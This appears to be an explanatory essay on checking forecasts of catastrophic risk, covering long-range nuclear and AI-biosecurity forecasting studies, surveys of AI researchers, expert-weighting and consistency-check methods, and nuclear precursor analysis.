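Philip Tetlock has data on a much longer period. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and well-educated generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

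| Mean Brier score, all periods | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists did clearly better than generalists on nuclear weapons but no better on borders. The researchers had expected nuclear specialists to exaggerate the spread of nuclear weapons, since alarm makes their field look important. Both groups overestimated it, but specialists did so less. When specialists gave a country a better than even chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 15 times out of 66, while generalists were wrong 37 times out of 83.

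The specialists' advantage was larger over 25 years than over shorter periods. A companion paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures discrimination as the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Over 25 years, this chance was 97% for the nuclear specialists and 89% for the generalists.

This is the best available evidence that anyone can forecast rare political events decades ahead, but it rests on very few events. Only three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea after its first test in 2006. Two of the three count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both 1988 and 1997. The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, four of them specialists, and the 1997 group had 34. Tetlock also chose topics that change slowly so that forecasters would have a fair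 chance.

The answer scale is a bigger problem. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who thought Brazil had a 4% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons gave the same answer as someone who thought it had a 0.01% chance, so the study could not test the distinctions that matter most for catastrophes.

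In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table shows each group's average answers beside the figures implied by that group's ten-year average if the yearly risk stays constant.

| Period | Specialists' answer | At constant risk | Generalists' answer | At constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
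| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' answers are fairly close to what a constant risk would imply. The generalists' answers rise too slowly to fit a constant risk, which could mean that the generalists expected the danger to fade, or that they started too high and did not adjust enough for the longer periods.

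The specialists earned the better Brier score (0.01 against 0.06, where lower is better) because nobody used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2022. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a nuclear war in the first ten years would have reversed the result, giving the specialists 0.85 against 0.73. The specialists' lead therefore depends on a single outcome and may have been partly luck.

Short-term accuracy was also no use for the longer periods. The two groups' estimates differed by one percentage point over 50 years and two over 100, so knowing which group was more accurate doesn't change the estimate for 2097. The researchers conclude the same, but they still think it would be a mistake to ignore good forecasters altogether.

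### Two errors about AI and biology

The Forecasting Research Institute has also studied whether AI could help someone cause an epidemic, and the forecasters it consulted made errors in opposite directions. In its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

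Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. By April 2025, a few months after the survey, researchers had found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it. Taken literally, the experts' answers now implied a risk five times their initial estimate.

A second study used a laboratory trial in which Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks needed to rebuild a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had the AI models of mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

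| Forecasters (median) | With internet only | With internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. About five novices succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't show whether AI slightly helped or hindered them. The true success rate with AI could be as high as about 13%, but is unlikely to be 27%. The virologists' forecasts seem to have been the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard laboratory work is for beginners, though the differences between the groups of forecasters could also be due to chance.

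An AI model can do very well on a written test about experiments while giving beginners little help in carrying them out. Forecasters underestimated how well models would do on the test and overestimated how much they would help beginners, and that help is probably closer to the danger. Anyone who had judged the forecasters on the written test alone would have concluded that they were too complacent about AI and biology.

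Accuracy in this trial did little to show whose catastrophe estimates to trust. Before seeing the results, the 77 forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median for the most accurate fifth was 0.18%, but the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. They therefore differed from each other far more than their median differed from the whole group's. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

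Before the results came out, the median in this survey was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier study, although AI had by then passed the virology test that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, so this doesn't prove inconsistency. But it suggests that people's answers about how an event would change their estimates are a poor guide to what forecasters will think when it happens.

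### Results from the AI expert panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and the first results agree with the tournament's. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems in the hard section of the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points.

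In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the "time horizon" measured by METR, which is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI model can complete with a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could handle tasks of 1.5 hours at a success rate of 80%. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

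Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares another group's median forecasts with the scores AI reached by the end of 2025. The forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and for the hacking test Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual). Several forecasts in this comparison were close enough to be useful, and none was far too high.

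All of these questions concern what AI can do, because tests of ability produce results every few months, while questions about harm take much longer to resolve. A panel can therefore build up a long record of forecasts about the speed of AI progress without anyone learning whether its members judge the danger well.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted estimates of AI catastrophe come from larger and simpler surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in California, has repeatedly asked researchers who have published at leading AI conferences about the effects of machines that outperform people at every task. It also asks them for the probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

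| AI Impacts survey | Responses | Response rate | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

Low response rates can bias survey results, since researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer. AI Impacts tried to limit this by revealing little about the survey's content in its invitations, but about 85% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 did not respond. About half of those who responded gave 5% or more. If none of the others would have done so, the true share would be only about 7.5%. That assumption is extreme, but we can't rule it out from the survey alone.

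The wording of the question also affects the estimates. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5%. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because people were unable to control AI, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. The second median was probably higher because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

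Forecasts of dates were even more sensitive to how the question was worded. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a 69-year difference seems hard to justify. Researchers' answers also implied later dates when they were given a year and asked for the probability than when they were given a probability and asked for the year.

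The forecast date for AI doing "every task" moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, while the median probability of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%. Perhaps researchers thought faster progress would make AI no more dangerous. Or many of them may use 5% to mean "unlikely but worth taking seriously", in which case news would not change their answer much.

### A millionfold difference

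An experiment with the public supports that second reading. As part of its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction. Some gave a percentage and others gave odds, such as 1 in 1,000. According to a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the estimates given as odds were lower by a factor of a million. The question was mathematically the same in both formats, yet this gap is larger than any disagreement between experts and superforecasters.

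People may naturally pick a whole number between 1 and 99 when asked for a percentage, and a large round number when asked for odds. Another commenter suspected that the examples of very unlikely events shown with the odds question affected answers more than the odds themselves did. Either way, most respondents did not seem to have a particular probability in mind before they read the question.

An Institute staff member replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, because the experts had already thought about the subject and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect is so large that experts could be less affected and still give very different answers in the two formats. If a change of format lowered their estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% chance of extinction from AI would become about 1 in 33,000. Randomly assigning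 experts to the two formats would test this. Until someone does that, the size of the error in the experts' percentages is unknown.

Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI catastrophe also gave higher estimates, on average, for biological threats and nuclear weapons. This could be reasonable, since someone who thinks that governments handle crises badly should be more worried about all three. But the pattern would also appear if some people use larger numbers than others or have a gloomier view of the world. In that case, a panel with too many gloomy members would overestimate every risk, and similar results for different risks would not be independent confirmation.

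Even so, people can rank the risks very differently. The median superforecaster considered nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause human extinction by 2100 (0.074% against 0.01%). The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that engineered pathogens pose about 30 times as much existential risk as nuclear war over the next century. His definition of existential risk also includes disasters that permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone, but that probably doesn't explain a reversal this large.

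### Should governments use these probabilities?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not rely on these probabilities. They considered three ways to justify a probability and found that none works for extinction from AI.

Estimates of the chance that advanced AI will cause extinction rest on personal judgment. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, but there is no such reference class for extinction caused by a new technology. There is also no theory that predicts how advanced AI will behave, comparable to the well-tested physics astronomers use to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact. A good record is a reason to trust someone's judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that records on ordinary questions don't show skill with very rare events, because a forecaster's score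 is barely worse if she says 1% when the true chance is far lower.

The evidence from the tournament fits their third objection well. The tournament found no link between accuracy and any view of long-term risk, and the experiment with odds shows how easily people's estimates of such risk change. Their first two objections are weaker for some other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and pandemics, because these have a history of near misses and smaller disasters, even if nobody has seen the worst case.

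They also argue that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that an estimate without an explanation gives citizens no reasoning to examine. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Defenders of such probabilities answer that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgment. The writer Scott Alexander, who had defended probabilities for one-off events earlier in 2024, argued that words such as "unlikely" are just as uncertain and less informative, and that good forecasters have shown skill on many one-off events. Tetlock and colleagues describe a similar reply to sceptics of long-range forecasting, which is that giving the best forecasters no weight at all assumes that everything learned from the past has suddenly stopped applying. The sceptics they describe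 worry more that a number will create false confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reply to Alexander that most one-off events, such as elections, have far more in common with past cases than extinction does.

How much the dispute matters depends on the policy. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Suppose a safety rule would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. If the rule costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.02%, so both groups should support it and the government doesn't need to decide who is right. If it costs $100 billion, the threshold rises to 2%, and only the worried group should support it.

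But someone who valued the loss at $1,000 trillion could justify the expensive rule at 0.02% too. When human survival is at stake, the value a government puts on the loss can matter as much as the probability, and no one can get that value from a forecasting record.

Researchers who study existential risk have also criticised the field's estimates. Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed ten methods in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020), ranging from one person's opinion to expert surveys and detailed models. They compared the methods by rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and value for policy, and found none best for every purpose. Their main complaint was that researchers kept quoting numbers from poor applications of these methods when better ones were available.

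Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied the same year in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. He agreed with much of the review and noticed that the review's easier methods tended to give worse results. A researcher can answer a survey question in thirty seconds, while a team may need years to model how a particular disaster could unfold. Baum also thought that researchers should begin with the decision someone has to make, because many decisions don't require a probability. For example, a government that already wants secure laboratories to prevent ordinary accidents can pay for them without settling whether the yearly risk of a catastrophic epidemic is 0.3% or 1.5%.

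## Which checks work before any outcome is known?

Several checks can expose a poor forecast of catastrophe before any outcome is known, though passing them doesn't confirm that a forecast is good. In the best-tested check, experts answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows, which shows whether their ranges are too narrow. The easiest check is to look for contradictions between a forecaster's own answers. Language models with more contradictions in their answers also tended to forecast worse. Prizes for predicting other forecasters' answers encourage effort, but they can also reward a mistake that everyone shares.

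### Questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke described the "classical model", a way of testing experts and weighting their answers, in a 1991 book. Before judging the quantity of interest, the experts answer "seed questions" about quantities that the analyst knows and they don't. In a study of blackouts, a seed question might be how many customers lost power in a particular storm. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports that analysts have since used methods of this kind for volcanic eruptions, food-borne disease and the effect of melting ice sheets on sea level.

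For each question, the expert gives three values. She should think that the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These values create four ranges, and if she is calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall in them. To measure how far the actual shares are from these, the analyst calculates

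T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in a range, p is the share that should have, and Σ means adding up over the four ranges. The calibration score is the chance that a calibrated expert would get a T at least this large.

Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 of the true answers fall in the four ranges. Each outer range contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.538, and each inner one contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = −0.162. The four add up to 0.751, so T is 20 × 0.751 = 15.0. The standard reference for this test, a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, gives a 0.0018 chance of a value at least that large.

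| True answers in the four ranges | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.0018 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |

The expert in the top row was badly overconfident, since six of the ten answers fell outside limits that should have contained about nine.

An expert could avoid this by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r is the fraction of this interval that one of the expert's four ranges covers, her information score for the question is Σ p ln(p/r). If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

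Each expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her average information score. If the overconfident expert in the top row typically gives the narrow ranges and the one in the second row gives the wide ranges, the second expert gets 94% of the weight. The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights, usually after dropping anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. RMS, by contrast, gave equal weight to the four scientists on its first hurricane panel.

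### Do the weights improve forecasts?

Some evidence suggests that the scores measure expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers beat students on both scores when the questions were technical. It also reports a comparison in which Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But the researchers judged the results by calibration multiplied by information, the same formula that sets the weights, which may have favoured Cooke's method.

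Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a harder test on 33 newer studies in 2017. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, compared with 32 when the same questions served both purposes. His weights scored higher because they produced narrower forecasts, but equal weights were better calibrated. That is a drawback when forecasting catastrophes, because a narrow range that misses an extreme loss can do more harm than a wide one.

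Ten seed questions are also very few. The critics Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020).

The calibration score is also not a proper score, so an expert can raise hers by giving answers she doesn't believe. Suppose her honest ranges would contain all ten true answers, five on each side of her middle values. If she is almost certain of two of the answers, she can set her range far too high for one and far too low for the other. The number of true answers below her ranges, in their lower parts, in their upper parts and above them can then change from 0, 5, 5, 0 to 1, 4, 4, 1, which raises her calibration score from 0.55 to 0.83.

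Calleo examines another weakness of the test, its assumption that the seed questions are independent. If they all concern prices in the same year, one unexpected shock can push most of the true answers above every expert's range. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real social science studies, 18–21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11–13 independent ones.

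A simple correction is to shrink T in proportion to the effective number of questions. If the ten questions in the example were equivalent to only six independent ones, the overconfident expert's T would fall from 15.0 to 9.0 and her calibration score would rise from 0.0018 to 0.029. The other expert's score would rise only from 0.83 to 0.91, so the two would now get about equal weight. Most real studies are less sensitive to the correction. When Calleo applied corrections of roughly this size to 45 published studies, more than 5% of the weight moved between experts in 29–44% of them.

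Even a perfect set of seed questions tests only knowledge of things that have already happened. An engineer who is well calibrated about past storms may still know little about how a faulty AI system could black out a country.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2030, a 10% chance that the first one will come in 2031–2035, and a 12% chance of one by the end of 2035. These can't all be right, because the first two outcomes exclude each other and together cover every way a catastrophe could happen by the end of 2035. If the first two probabilities are right, the third should be 20%.

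If she accepted bets at these odds, an opponent could make a guaranteed profit. He would sell her bets on the two periods for 10 cents each and buy a bet on the whole period from her for 12 cents, with every bet paying $1. If a catastrophe came by 2035, he would pay her $1 and collect $1, and otherwise nobody would pay anything, so he would keep 8 cents either way.

The contradiction shows that she has made a mistake, but not where. She could raise the last figure to 20%, cut the middle one to 2%, or change all three.

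Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether models that contradict themselves like this are also less accurate. They gave language models sets of logically related questions, applied ten checks, and measured each contradiction by the profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against the model. They then calculated the models' Brier scores on questions that resolved in mid-2024, taken from forecasting sites or written from news articles. The table gives the correlation between the two measures for some of the checks. A positive number means models with larger contradictions tended to have worse Brier scores.

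| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chance of both A and B fits the chance of each | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Same question in other words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Chances of yes and no add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Chance of A or B fits the chance of each | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

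The check on conditional probabilities was the most useful, perhaps because passing it requires some understanding of how events are connected. The simplest check, whether the probabilities of yes and no add up to 100%, was useless on the news questions.

Stronger models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which could explain part of the correlation. If a standard exam is a fair measure of strength, then strength doesn't explain all of it, because the models' error rates on one such exam correlated less strongly with their Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38) than the ten checks combined did. Paleka and colleagues tested a limited set of models, all from 2024, so the results may not apply to newer models or to people.

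Consistency is also easy to fake. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions, the answers became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. A contradiction is therefore a reason to distrust a forecaster, but a forecaster can learn to pass the checks without learning more about the world.

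Their pass mark is also too lenient for catastrophes. If a forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its not happening, they measure the contradiction as

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

and count 0.01 or more as a failure. Answers of 50% and 60% just fail. But a forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 0.01% chance, and gives no catastrophe a 99% chance, gets 0.008 and passes, although her second answer implies a risk 100 times as high as her first. For small risks, a tester should compare the ratio of the two answers instead.

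A forecaster's estimate should also agree with what she says would change it. Her probability today must equal the average of her probabilities with and without some future event, weighted by how likely the event is. For example, the biosecurity experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test. An expert who gave both answers could be consistent only if she thought AI had at most a 20% chance of doing so in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. (The rule applies to one person's answers, and the medians of a group can break it even if every member is consistent.)

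These checks cannot detect an error that affects all of a forecaster's beliefs. For example, someone who overestimates every danger tenfold but works out the consequences carefully will pass all of them.

### Predicting other forecasters

If nobody will learn the answer to a question for decades, an organiser can still pay forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters with good records into two separate groups and rewards each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median.

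*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains the incentives with an example in which three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. Any of these answers wins if everyone chooses it, so they might all settle on zero. But if they know that one of them always does the serious work, and that anyone who does it will reach the same number, the other two have to do it too in order to win.

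Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that resolved less than four weeks later, on subjects such as oil prices, the weather and Covid-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first got no reward for accuracy, the second could win prizes for forecasts close to the outcomes, and the third could win the same prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the table, lower numbers mean smaller errors.

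| Group | Median error, single best guess | Median error, full range |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for predicting outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for predicting superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Both kinds of reward improved accuracy. People who predicted the superforecasters' answers did as well on their best guesses as people who predicted the outcomes, but slightly worse on their ranges. However, the superforecasters were themselves accurate. If they had all made the same mistake, the prizes would have gone to people who copied or anticipated it.

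In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. Karger and colleagues say the resulting recommendations look good in hindsight. This is weaker evidence than the first study provides, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under the policies the government did not choose.

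For catastrophes, the incentives can also discourage honesty. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%, can expect to score best by answering 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that if everyone has a strong record, nobody has much reason to expect the others to be biased. They also suggest large teams, so that important information is unlikely to be held by only one person. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a useful article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But people who read the same newspapers and belong to the same profession don't search independently. RMS's first two hurricane panels agreed closely enough that they would have scored very well at predicting each other, yet both expected more hurricanes than occurred.

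Some researchers want to use scores based on other people's forecasts to decide whose estimates of existential risk to trust. Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 that tournaments should also score forecasters on how well they predict others' judgments about long-range scenarios. One attraction is that such scores are available at once, whereas it takes around 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*.

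In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts and superforecasters who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts also tend to be better at predicting events, this is evidence for the lower estimates.

But the same pattern could appear without any difference in skill, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the median estimate of a risk is 1%. Someone who also believes 1% and expects others to agree predicts the median exactly. Someone who believes 20% might predict a median of 10%, which is nine points too high. Nobody can guess more than one point too low, since no probability is below zero. People with high estimates would therefore score worse on average, whether or not they were right about the risk. A fairer test would compare people with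 similar estimates, or use questions on which the worried group is closer to the median.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Dražen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at MIT, proposed a different way to reward honest answers in 2004 and called it the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents answer a question and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. Part of each person's score is

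ln(actual share who gave her answer / average share that people predicted)

so she gains if her answer is more common than people expected. (The average is a geometric mean, and the rest of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.)

Suppose a regulator asks engineers whether their plant has hidden a near miss. If 30% say yes but respondents predicted 15% on average, everyone who said yes scores ln(30/15) = 0.69, and everyone who said no scores about ln(70/85) = −0.19. An engineer who has seen a near miss hidden will treat her experience as evidence that hiding them is common, and expect colleagues without that experience to underestimate how common it is. She should therefore expect a better score for an honest yes than for a false no.

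Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. In a 2012 study by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec, 1.7% of psychologists who had this incentive admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of those without it. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since few people would falsely confess to something so serious.

The method could therefore help a regulator collect reports of near misses, which people know about and have reasons to hide. It is less useful for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because an expert can be honest and still be wrong. If 20% of experts share a mistaken belief and everyone expects only 10% to hold it, those experts will earn a bonus for it. The theory also assumes many respondents with similar starting beliefs, whereas a panel on catastrophic risk may have only a dozen members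 whose starting beliefs differ widely.

### Questions that would change the estimate

Forecasters cannot check an estimate for 2100 any time soon, but they can look for earlier events that would change it. In a conditional tree, an expert names an event that may happen within a few years and gives its probability. She then estimates the chance of catastrophe if the event happens and if it does not.

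Suppose an expert gives AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. The table compares two imaginary questions that will resolve by 2030.

| Question | Chance of yes | Chance of catastrophe if yes | If no | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI system cause an accident that kills 1,000 people? | 10% | 11% | 1% | 9.0 |
| Does an AI model pass a particular exam? | 50% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 0.16 |

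Both rows are consistent with her 2% estimate (for the accident, 10% × 11% + 90% × 1% = 2%). The last column shows the average squared change in her estimate, with changes measured in percentage points. By this measure, the accident question is 56 times as informative, although its answer will probably be no. The measure is proportional to how much she should expect learning the answer to improve her Brier score on the catastrophe.

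For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who came up with 75 questions whose answers might change their views on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their own probabilities. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were about nine times as informative on average as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the public can now forecast extinction together with the four most informative earlier questions.

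The study shows that interviews can produce questions that forecasters *expect* to find informative, but not that the answers will reveal much about extinction. If the imaginary accident happened, the expert should raise her estimate from 2% to 11%, but the accident would not prove that 11% was right. People may also fail to change their minds in the way they said they would, which may have happened when AI passed the virology test.

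Organisers can at least check whether people change their forecasts as they said they would, by keeping the original answers and asking the same people again when the earlier questions resolve. They should also use several related questions, since one result can be a fluke. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* recommends an approach by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, in which clusters of questions give early signs of which of several imagined futures is coming.

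### Near misses

Industries with frequent small failures can use those failures to estimate the rate of large ones. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) defines a precursor as an observed event that resembles the start of an accident and could have become one if more had gone wrong. Analysts take the steps that happened from the record and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance of the remaining steps to an accident.

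For example, suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the grid and one of its two backup generators fails. If the other generator has a 1-in-100 chance of failing too, and operators have a 1-in-10 chance of not restoring power in time, the event has a 1-in-1,000 chance of damaging the reactor core. Ten such events in 500 reactor-years would imply an accident rate of 10 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year.

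The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme of this kind since soon after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That accident had a precursor in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators misread the situation, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. In 1978 an expert review had recommended that the NRC study such events more closely.

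The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that a contractor reads the reports that nuclear plant operators must file and screens out about 85% of them. Analysts then adapt a computer model of the plant to fit each remaining event. An event usually counts as a precursor if it had at least a 1-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage, or raised the chance of core damage by at least that much. The NRC reports events to Congress when that figure is 1 in 1,000 or more. In one of these, at Davis-Besse in 1985, the plant lost its main water supply to the steam generators, an operator mistakenly shut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve failed to close properly. Analysts put the chance of core damage at 1 in 100.

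The programme's first estimate of the accident rate came from *Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents*, which identified 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. From these, the NRC estimated a rate of severe core damage as high as 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year, 90 times the 1-in-20,000 chance of a core melt in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Three events contributed most to the estimate, including Three Mile Island, which was an actual accident rather than a near miss. The NRC later described the report as controversial because of its high estimate.

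American power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without core damage. At 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, there should have been about 18, so the rate can't have stayed that high. But the estimate may still have been right for the 1970s, because the industry made many changes after Three Mile Island. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* found signs of a lower rate in 1980 and 1981. Nobody can tell how much of the difference came from safer plants and how much from an estimate that was too high.

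The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024 and 74 for the decade from 2015, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of the 74, both involving a loss of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. A count of near misses can therefore be misleading, since without those two events the decade would still have had 72 precursors but only about a third of the risk. If analysts misjudged either event, the total risk would change substantially.

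The estimate of the remaining steps also depends on the plant model, and it omits any danger the model omits. Suppose two generators each have a 1-in-100 chance of failing. If their failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood, both will fail about 1 time in 900. Ayoub and colleagues assume that between 2% and 20% of failures within a safety system have such a shared cause, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) puts the frequency of nuclear events costing over $1 billion at about 100 times what the industry's models implied.

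Precursor analysis would be harder for AI. Analysts have incidents to study, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but no tested model of the steps between a break-in and a catastrophe. They could count and compare incidents, but any probability of catastrophe they derived would come almost entirely from their own judgment about those steps.

### Asking the same question in different ways

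Members of the public gave very different estimates of the probability of extinction depending on whether they answered in percentages or odds. An organiser should therefore check whether experts do the same, by asking each of them for the same probability in several formats, preferably on different days.

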